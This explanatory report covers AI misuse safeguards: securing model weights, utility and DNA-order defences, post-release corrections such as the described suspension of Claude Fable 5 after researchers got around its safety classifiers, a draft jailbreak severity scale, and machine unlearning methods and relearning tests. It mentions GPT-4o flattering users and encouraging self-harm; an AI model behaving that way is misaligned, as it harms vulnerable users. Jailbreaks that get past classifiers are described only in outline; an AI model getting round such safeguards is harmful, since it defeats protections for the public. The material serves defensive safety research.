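The third level assumes about ten experienced specialists working for several months with up to $1 million, while the fifth assumes about a thousand exceptionally skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion.

The recommended measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them and preparing for dishonest insiders. These measures conflict somewhat with running a popular service, which needs the weights on many computers. Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level would require help from governments and years of further work.

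The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal rules requiring developers to secure model weights. Developers save money by spending less on security, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so voluntary standards are a weak way to protect the most dangerous models.

### Defences at water and power companies

A utility can protect itself even from attackers who use models without safeguards. The most useful measure is to separate the industrial network from the office network and both from the internet. The few remaining connections should pass through a guarded point that allows only necessary traffic. Some utilities use one-way devices, which let readings out of the plant but physically prevent commands from getting in.

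Strong authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from an app or a hardware key. An AI agent can guess passwords quickly, but a correct guess doesn't give it the code or key. Unique passwords would also have made the Aliquippa attack much harder, and a password was enough to stop the attacker at the gateway in Monterrey.

Neither measure gives complete protection. Engineers and equipment suppliers often need remote access, and an attacker who takes over one of their computers may be able to use a permitted connection. Many older controllers can't check who is sending a command, so anyone who gets onto the industrial network can operate them. Small utilities may lack the staff to set up and maintain these defences. Crews who can run the plant by hand are a valuable last defence, as they were in Ukraine and Aliquippa.

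AI can help defenders find weaknesses, but defenders still have to repair them. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. Repair delays are especially serious for utilities, which can't easily stop a plant to update its software. Disconnecting an exposed controller protects it immediately, even from flaws that nobody has found yet.

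### Screening DNA orders

Outside the model, one of the best places to stop a biological attack is at the companies that make DNA to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works whether the attacker got advice from a chatbot, a textbook or an expert, as long as they need to buy DNA.

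Not every company has to screen, so a malicious customer can look for a careless supplier. The Belfer Center points out that US rules have improved screening for federally funded research but don't bind all private suppliers. Voluntary screening by the large suppliers still helps, but much less than a rule covering every supplier would.

Biological design models also make dangerous proteins harder to detect, because a new protein may do the same thing as a known one without closely resembling it. In a Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software missed many AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the designs that seemed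 most likely to work.

The researchers judged the designs by computer and did not make the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous, but it shows that a weakness created by AI can be repaired before anyone is known to have used it. Because of the remaining 3%, suppliers can't rely on sequence checks alone and also need to know who their customers are.

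Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND-led plan that combines restrictions on materials, controls on dangerous information, detection of misuse, and deterrence. The plan counts preparation for outbreaks as a form of deterrence, because an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail. Vaccines and disease monitoring would also help against natural outbreaks.

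## What can be done when a danger is found after release?

Tests before release can miss a dangerous ability, and users may get past safeguards that held up in testing. A model can also become more dangerous after release, as people connect it to new tools or learn to get more out of it. A deployment correction is any step a developer takes to limit a model it has already released. Some corrections take only minutes on a served model, but hardly any of them work on an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't control the copies.

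### Five kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the possible steps into five kinds. It discusses speed and cost only in general terms, so the last two columns of this table are rough estimates based on what each step involves.

| Correction | Examples | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Banning an account; serving only approved customers | Minutes to hours | Small for one account, large if most customers lose access |
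| Limiting frequency | Capping requests per hour or the number of users | Minutes to hours | Slows heavy users, and a single harmful answer can still get through |
| Restricting abilities or features | Switching off fine-tuning; filtering answers; removing a dangerous skill | Hours to switch off a feature, days or weeks for a new filter, probably longer to remove a skill | More refusals, or worse performance on legitimate work |
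| Restricting uses | Banning high-risk applications; cutting the model off from the web and other tools | Hours for tools, longer for rules that customers must follow | Some products stop working, and the developer has to know its customers |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market; cutting the power; destroying the model | Hours | Everyone loses the model, and products built on it may fail |

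A developer can combine these measures. For example, if someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer could keep the model running for customers whose safety depended on it and move everyone else to the previous model until it had fixed the problem.

Most of the steps limit a danger without removing its cause. O'Brien and colleagues call fixing the cause "remediation", which may mean changing the model itself. This takes longer because the developer has to check that the repair works and hasn't broken something else. Machine unlearning would be a form of remediation.

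Shutdown is the simplest correction and usually the most disruptive. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. Once an emergency service or a power company has built a model into its work, people could die if it is suddenly switched off. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree with such customers in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model or human operators. They also want developers to decide who can order a shutdown. In one of their scenarios, the chief executive is asleep when the danger appears, and the head of the security team shuts the model down without waiting for permission.

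A company that acts cautiously may also lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same problem. This gives developers a reason to wait, or to choose a milder correction than the danger requires.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

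Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US government that his company's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's classifiers, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which summarises a Politico report. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was responding to a government request for feedback.

Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. In three calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that they had misunderstood the problem. The Commerce Department then ordered the company not to give foreign nationals, including its employees, access to either model without a licence, wherever they were. The order threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned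 of curbs on top AI models* reports.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order. He then got an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so customers still had a fallback.

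The shutdown disrupted users, but probably only modestly. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report published in The Spokesman-Review, quotes a Seattle entrepreneur who was using Fable 5 to build his company's software. He said that losing it would slow him down but not stop his business. The model was three days old, so few people could have come to depend on it. Shutting down a model after a year of use would be much more disruptive.

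On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described in The Straits Times (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

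The published remedy was the new safety classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that the model was worse than before and refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic did not announce any change to the model's underlying capabilities. The skills that had worried the government were apparently still in the weights, and a different jailbreak might expose them. A classifier was a sensible quick fix because Glasswing partners needed those skills to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic could add one to Fable 5 without weakening Mythos 5.

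### Was the suspension justified?

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws.

Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but some outside experts agree. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the report, told The Atlantic that it seemed to describe ordinary defensive work (The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*). More than 100 security specialists and technology executives signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that other models could find the same kinds of flaws and that the order deprived defenders of their best tools (The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*).

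The government has not published a technical case for the order, and its officials mostly talked about trust. One of them blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others told the Washington Post that they had begun to consider sanctions weeks earlier. They had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get early access to Mythos, but the company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

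Anthropic quickly revoked that company's access. The officials say they waited days for the names of the new recipients, but a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the partner's name. The same person said the government first threatened export controls on 12 June itself.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without going through the voluntary testing set up by the executive order of 2 June. This complaint is weak because the order was a week old when Fable 5 came out, and it gave officials 60 days to develop the process.

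The two sides also seem to differ on how serious the flaws were. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports of concerns that the bypass made it possible to find previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known. Independently testing the same requests on older models could largely settle the matter.

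On the public evidence, the suspension looks out of proportion to this bypass. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told the Post, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." The officials' complaint about the extra recipients of Mythos was more serious, but withdrawing Fable 5 from the public did little to address it.

Suspending Fable 5 for a few days while experts checked it would have been a reasonable precaution. A large technology company had warned officials about a new and very capable model, and nobody had yet compared it carefully with older ones. Keeping it offline for nineteen days is harder to justify if the comparison with weaker models was as clear as Anthropic says.

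### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that the company and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. The scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners would give them one. The table shows what earns a low or high score on each of the scale's four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
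| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start applying temporary protections as soon as it confirms their severity.

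A scale like this needs to give capability gain special weight. Suppose each of the four criteria were scored from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that anyone could find and use but revealed nothing new would score 0, 0, 4 and 4. One that helped experts with many kinds of attack but was very hard to find and use would score 4, 4, 0 and 0. Adding the scores would give both jailbreaks 8, although the first is close to harmless.

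A jailbreak's score can also change quickly. The jailbreak becomes easier to find once someone posts it online, and its capability gain falls as ordinary models catch up. Developers would have to rate each jailbreak more than once, and it would help to have someone other than the model's owner check the ratings.

Nobody can rate a jailbreak until researchers have somewhere to report it. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. The programme doesn't pay for reports or cover biological and chemical weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* still considers it unusually open, because most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes entirely.

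An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute in June, since both sides could have discussed the same four questions, but it would not have resolved the officials' complaints about who had access to Mythos.

### Who can order a model's withdrawal?

US federal law has no procedure designed for withdrawing a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. It relied on its power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on its power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a technology will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

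According to Mondaq's analysis, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would explicitly give the department power over remote access, which suggests that existing law may not do so. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, partly on the grounds that it exceeded the department's authority.

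Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing misuse, because they restrict people by nationality rather than by what they do with the model. The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If Anthropic could have told them apart, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using the model while a hospital in Canada lost access.

A request from the government can also be enough to limit a release. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical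 facts.

The European Union has such a law. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may hold talks with the developer first, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. This procedure gives a company more chance to respond than Anthropic had in June, but it would probably take much longer than an afternoon.

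### Why none of this reaches open-weight copies

A withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while a recall aims to take existing copies out of use. Only withdrawal is practical for an open-weight model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

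Account bans, request limits and filters don't work on downloaded copies of a model, and people have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

Running a large model for many users takes a lot of specialised hardware, most of which belongs to a few large cloud companies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help detect a harmful service and shut it down, even if they didn't develop the model. This might stop an attacker who needs hundreds of copies running at once, but it would not stop someone who runs one copy on their own machine.

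Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best hosted models, but not by much. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025 that may no longer hold. The open letter about Fable 5 likewise said that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading American ones.

Restricting a served model therefore mainly gives defenders time. In the case of Amazon's bypass it gave them none, if Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7, which comes from a family of open-weight models, could already do the same things. For the most advanced skills of Mythos 5, it might give them several months to repair their software. This helps only if they use the time, and many utilities are slow to install updates.

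Open-weight models can also make served models less safe. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to develop jailbreaks for a more capable model faster than its developer can block them, so the developer has to take its model offline.

The developer of an open-weight model has to make any corrections before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing such models in stages, beginning with limited access, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still improve the safeguards or change its plans. After publication, only the protections the developer has built into the weights go with every copy.

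## How does machine unlearning work?

Researchers first developed machine unlearning to remove personal data from trained models. Current methods for language models train the model to do badly on a chosen set of examples while behaving as before on everything else. In 2024, one of these methods lowered three models' scores on a test of hazardous knowledge almost to the level of guessing. The models kept nearly all their general knowledge but lost much of their knowledge of ordinary virology.

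### The right to be forgotten

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data in certain circumstances. This right is often called the right to be forgotten. *Memory Undone* (2026) describes a mismatch between the legal right and what engineers can remove from a neural network.

Cao and Yang introduced the idea of machine unlearning in 2015, according to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Their method works for models that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. The simplest case is an average. Suppose 1,000 people have a total height of 170,000 cm, and someone 180 cm tall asks to be removed from the data. Subtracting 180 from the total and dividing by 999 gives exactly the same average as if that person had never been measured.

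*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) presents similar shortcuts for a simple method of sorting records into groups. On average, these made deletion more than 100 times as efficient as rerunning the method from scratch.

Each step of training a neural network depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. A record used early therefore slightly affects every later step, and nobody knows how to subtract its influence afterwards.

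*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard for success. The resulting model must be indistinguishable from one that was never trained on the removed data. The standard can't require a particular set of weights, because training involves chance (the software shuffles the examples, for instance), so two runs on the same data produce different models. Instead, unlearning succeeds if training on all the data and then unlearning some of it gives the same distribution of possible models as training without that data from the start.

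Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of unlearning is stricter than differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence a model. Their definition requires a forgotten record to have no influence at all, while differential privacy still allows each record a little, since otherwise the model couldn't learn anything.

Inspecting the weights can't show whether a model meets this standard, because different data can produce the same weights. The assurance has to come from the procedure that produced the model.

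### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning meets the strict standard. The obvious method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, but for a leading language model this would mean repeating all of pretraining.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a way to remove data with less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains a small model on each. The small models then vote on every answer. Each record is in only one shard, so removing it requires retraining only one small model. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a copy of the weights before adding each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the record was added.

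With 20 shards and 50 slices in each, removing a single record could be up to 510 times as fast as full retraining. The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of requests grows. Eight records chosen at random will typically be spread across about seven shards, so the developer has to retrain about a third of the small models. In a test on shopping records, SISA handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

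The method did much worse on a harder task, recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs. Handling 39 deletion requests was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each small model was trained on too few pictures. Starting from models already trained on other pictures reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

SISA would be little help to a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a language model already in use. It requires dividing the data into shards before training, which ordinary training doesn't do. Even if the developer had done this, the documents that teach a model virology would probably be spread across all the shards, so the model for each one would need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards, or about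 60 requests for 20 shards. Researchers are still developing the method for smaller problems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove a whole category from an image classifier.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning fine-tunes the existing model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data. This takes far less computing than retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is gone. The result is also hard to check, because the developer would have to retrain the model without the data to have a comparison.

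Researchers can avoid this problem on a small scale with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget some of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers can therefore produce a proper comparison model by repeating only the short fine-tuning stage, without the authors the first model is meant to forget.

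Such a comparison is impractical for what a large model learned about biology in pretraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main families of approximate methods and concluded that none produces the equivalent of a retrained model.

### Removing data and removing a capability

The privacy standard covers removing data, but a developer worried about misuse wants to remove a capability. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the developer knows exactly which records to remove. General knowledge is harder to remove because a model learns it from many documents. Skills that combine several kinds of knowledge are even harder to remove because nobody can trace them to particular examples.

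A model can meet one goal and fail the other. A model retrained without a certain dangerous paper has perfectly unlearned it, but may still be able to work out the paper's contents from textbooks. Another model might give useless answers about the whole subject and still differ greatly from a retrained one. The first result would satisfy a privacy regulator, while the second would be more useful against a poisoner.

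In a privacy case, the forget set (the examples the model should lose) is the complete list of what has to go, but in a misuse case it is only a sample. The developer hopes that the effect will spread to other hazardous material but not to harmless material that resembles it.

### A forget loss and a retain loss

A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what its developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. Many approximate methods use a loss with two parts:

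total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model unlearns the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model's behaviour changes or worsens on the retain set, the examples on which it should stay the same. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss.

Without a retain loss, a model could achieve a low loss by answering "I don't know" to everything. If α is too large, however, the easiest way to keep the total loss low is to change almost nothing, so the model forgets very little.

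In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried different weights for the retain loss when unlearning TOFU's fictional authors. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 helped the model keep more of its general ability, as one would expect, but also helped it forget the authors better. Above 2, it forgot them less well. The researchers suspect that the retain examples help the model keep the usual form of an answer, so that it gives a well-formed but wrong answer about a forgotten author, as a retrained model would.

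A retain set can cover only a small part of what a large model knows. If nothing in it resembles a particular useful skill, the retain loss gives that skill little direct protection.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights to increase its prediction error on the forget set. Ordinary training does the opposite, using gradient descent to reduce prediction error.

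The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The error is 0.69 when *p* is a half, 4.6 when it is one in a hundred, and 13.8 when it is one in a million. To increase the error, the developer flips its sign and uses the result as the forget loss:

forget loss = average of log *p* over the forget set

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, but this doesn't necessarily undo the learning. It starts from the finished weights and takes a new path rather than retracing the original steps, as Shankar and colleagues point out.

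Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. It lowers log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct next word, and log *p* can keep falling forever. The model computes *p* by giving each possible next word a score and turning the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the push on the correct word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it fades as the model learns. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of this push but not its size, so the push is strongest on answers the model has already lost. For example, 1 − *p* is 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, but 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. This also damages harmless knowledge, which depends on many of the same weights.

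In Zhang and colleagues' tests on TOFU, gradient ascent briefly brought the model closer to the retrained one before it began to produce gibberish, which they call "catastrophic collapse". When they tried to remove 1% of the authors, the best result came at the sixth step. A developer could stop at the right moment, but that moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

### Negative preference optimisation

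Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that slows down as the model forgets. They adapted it from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses only the rejected answers, which are the contents of the forget set.

Let *r* be the probability the model now gives to an answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. The forget loss is:

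forget loss = average of (2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this one can't fall below zero. For each answer, the push on the weights is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by:

*W* = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

At the start of training, *r* is 1, so *W* is also 1 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, *W* falls to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, once the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. At a hundredth, *W* is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02, so the push is about 2% of its starting strength. *W* is calculated separately for each answer, so the training continues to push hard on answers whose probability has not yet fallen much.

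A smaller β weakens the brake. With β = 0.1, *W* would still be about 0.77 when the probability had fallen to a hundredth of its starting value. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the model's drift from the original but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simple kind of classifier. With gradient ascent, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of training steps. With NPO, it grows only with the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase in steps eventually adds roughly the same distance.

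NPO also did better in practice. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare each unlearned model's answers about the forgotten authors with those of a retrained model. When they removed 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO produced a model whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model's. At 10%, only NPO combined with a retain loss passed the test while keeping most of the model's general ability. After they adjusted the balance between the two losses, this combination passed even when they removed 90%.

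This is good evidence that NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, but weaker evidence that it could remove dangerous knowledge. A test that fails to find a difference between two models doesn't prove that they are the same. Invented authors are also unusually easy to unlearn, because the model had learned about them in one short round of fine-tuning and hardly anything else it knew depended on them. Knowledge of virology, by contrast, is spread through pretraining and overlaps with the rest of biology.

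After NPO, the model tended to give fluent but wrong answers about the authors it had been trained to forget. In a dangerous subject, such answers might mislead an attacker, since the beginners in the laboratory trial could not reliably recognise plausible mistakes, but they could mislead a student in the same way. Training the model to reply "I don't know" would be more honest, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests this made models say they didn't know the answers to common-sense questions too.

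### Representation misdirection

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Gradient ascent and NPO instead use the model's output probabilities.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and chooses one layer, usually a fairly early one. RMU then uses these two losses:

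forget loss = average of ‖*h* − *c* × *u*‖² over the words of the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖*h* − *h₀*‖² over the words of the harmless text

For each word or piece of a word, *h* is the activation in the model the developer is changing, and *h₀* is the activation in the frozen copy. The direction *u* is a fixed list of random numbers, scaled to have length 1. The number *c* sets how far along that direction the activations should go. The bars with the small 2 stand for the squared distance between two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

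Suppose activations were lists of only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10. The target is then (6, 8). If a hazardous word has the activation (3, 1), its forget loss is (6 − 3)² + (8 − 1)² = 58. Training moves the activations of all hazardous words towards (6, 8), so the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal whatever the text was about.

Suppose a harmless word had the activation (2, 5) in the original model and has drifted to (2, 4). Its retain loss is 1. For one of their models, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200, so this small drift would add 1,200 to the total, far more than the 58 from the hazardous word. Training therefore strongly penalizes changes to how the model processes harmless text.

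The direction has no meaning. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues tried to steer the activations towards those of a novice, but found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, and a random direction worked just as well. Later layers apparently can't use activations that large. Relying on size may also be a weakness, since Barez and colleagues cite later work suggesting that RMU can fail if a model's activations on hazardous text are already larger than the target.

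RMU takes little compute to run. It changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues used at most 500 rounds of updates. Most of the work is choosing the texts and finding good settings for the layer, *c* and α.

### How experts built the WMDP benchmark

To find out whether RMU worked, Li and colleagues needed a test of hazardous knowledge that they could publish without helping attackers. They created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

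Academics and technical consultants described how someone might try to develop an attack in each field, then wrote questions about knowledge that such a person would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, but not that information itself. This is why the benchmark is called a proxy. Li and colleagues removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two further specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the benchmark against US export controls.

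Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. One of their models scored similarly on these and on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in for more dangerous ones, although they checked only one model and one subject.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may be able to output many separate facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

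Li and colleagues tried to unlearn biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but not chemistry. They thought the chemistry questions were useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, but were less sure that removing that knowledge would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities. Their results are therefore no evidence that unlearning works for chemical weapons.

### The 2024 results

For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used the research papers that the experts had used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had an AI model select the most relevant ones. The retain set was general encyclopaedia articles. They also prepared a retain set of harmless biology papers, but text so similar to the forget set tended to teach the model the unlearned material again.

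They applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. The last column is for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge across many school and university subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
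| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Each question has four possible answers, so a model that has completely unlearned the material should score about 25% by guessing. A score far below that would suggest that the model retains some of the knowledge, because it has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to avoid the right ones consistently.

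Guessing also affects how to read the other scores. If Zephyr knew the answers to some biology questions and guessed the rest, a score of 63.7% would mean that it knew about 52% of them, and 31.2% would mean that it still knew about 8%. That 8% is unlikely to be luck, since pure guessing on 1,273 questions would nearly always give a score between 22% and 28%. Some hazardous knowledge may have survived, or the model may have used ordinary biology to rule out a few wrong answers.

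RMU did far better than the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr. One of these, LLMU, which uses gradient ascent as part of its loss, reduced the biology score by only about four points, to 59.5%, while general knowledge fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00 with LLMU, but only to 7.10 with RMU. The older methods might have done somewhat better if their inventors had applied them, but the gap is large.

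The small losses in general knowledge are misleading, though, because MMLU averages many subjects, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Losses were much larger in the two subjects closest to the forget sets. Yi-34B's score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology, which is no better than guessing, and from 84% to 46% in computer security. Its college biology score fell by only about five points. RMU could separate hazardous virology from biology in general, but not from the virology that a student or nurse might need. The retain set contained only encyclopaedia articles, which provided little information about which virology to keep.

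RMU also had an advantage on the biology test because its forget set contained the papers the questions were based on. A developer facing an unfamiliar danger might not know which papers to include. Testing on the private questions only partly addresses this problem, because they came from the same process as the public ones.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The three models were small even in 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions, and today's leading models are far more capable. They can also reason at length and look things up, which a multiple-choice test of memory doesn't measure. Still, the results showed that a short round of fine-tuning with RMU could greatly reduce a model's score on a broad hazardous subject without severely damaging the model. Li and colleagues also reported that further training on the forget set brought the cybersecurity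 score back up, so a score near 25% doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

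## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning usually hides knowledge rather than removing it. Researchers who look for unlearned knowledge tend to find much of it still in the weights, at least if the model learned it in pretraining. The clearest exception so far is a set of random birthdays that researchers taught a model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn.

Hidden knowledge may be safe enough in a hosted model if users can't extract it with prompts. It is much less safe in an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can train it further. Researchers therefore pay most attention to relearning, in which unlearned knowledge returns after a small amount of further training.

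### A test that retrains on some of the facts

The simplest test for relearning is to train the model on the forget set again and see whether its score recovers. Li and colleagues did this with the cybersecurity questions. But a recovery is hard to interpret, because the extra training may have taught the model the material from scratch.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger devised a way to test whether retraining reveals hidden knowledge or teaches it again. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. They choose the facts so that the ones used for retraining don't help anyone guess the others. If the model can then also answer questions about the other facts, those facts must have still been in the model after unlearning, and retraining only made it answer again.

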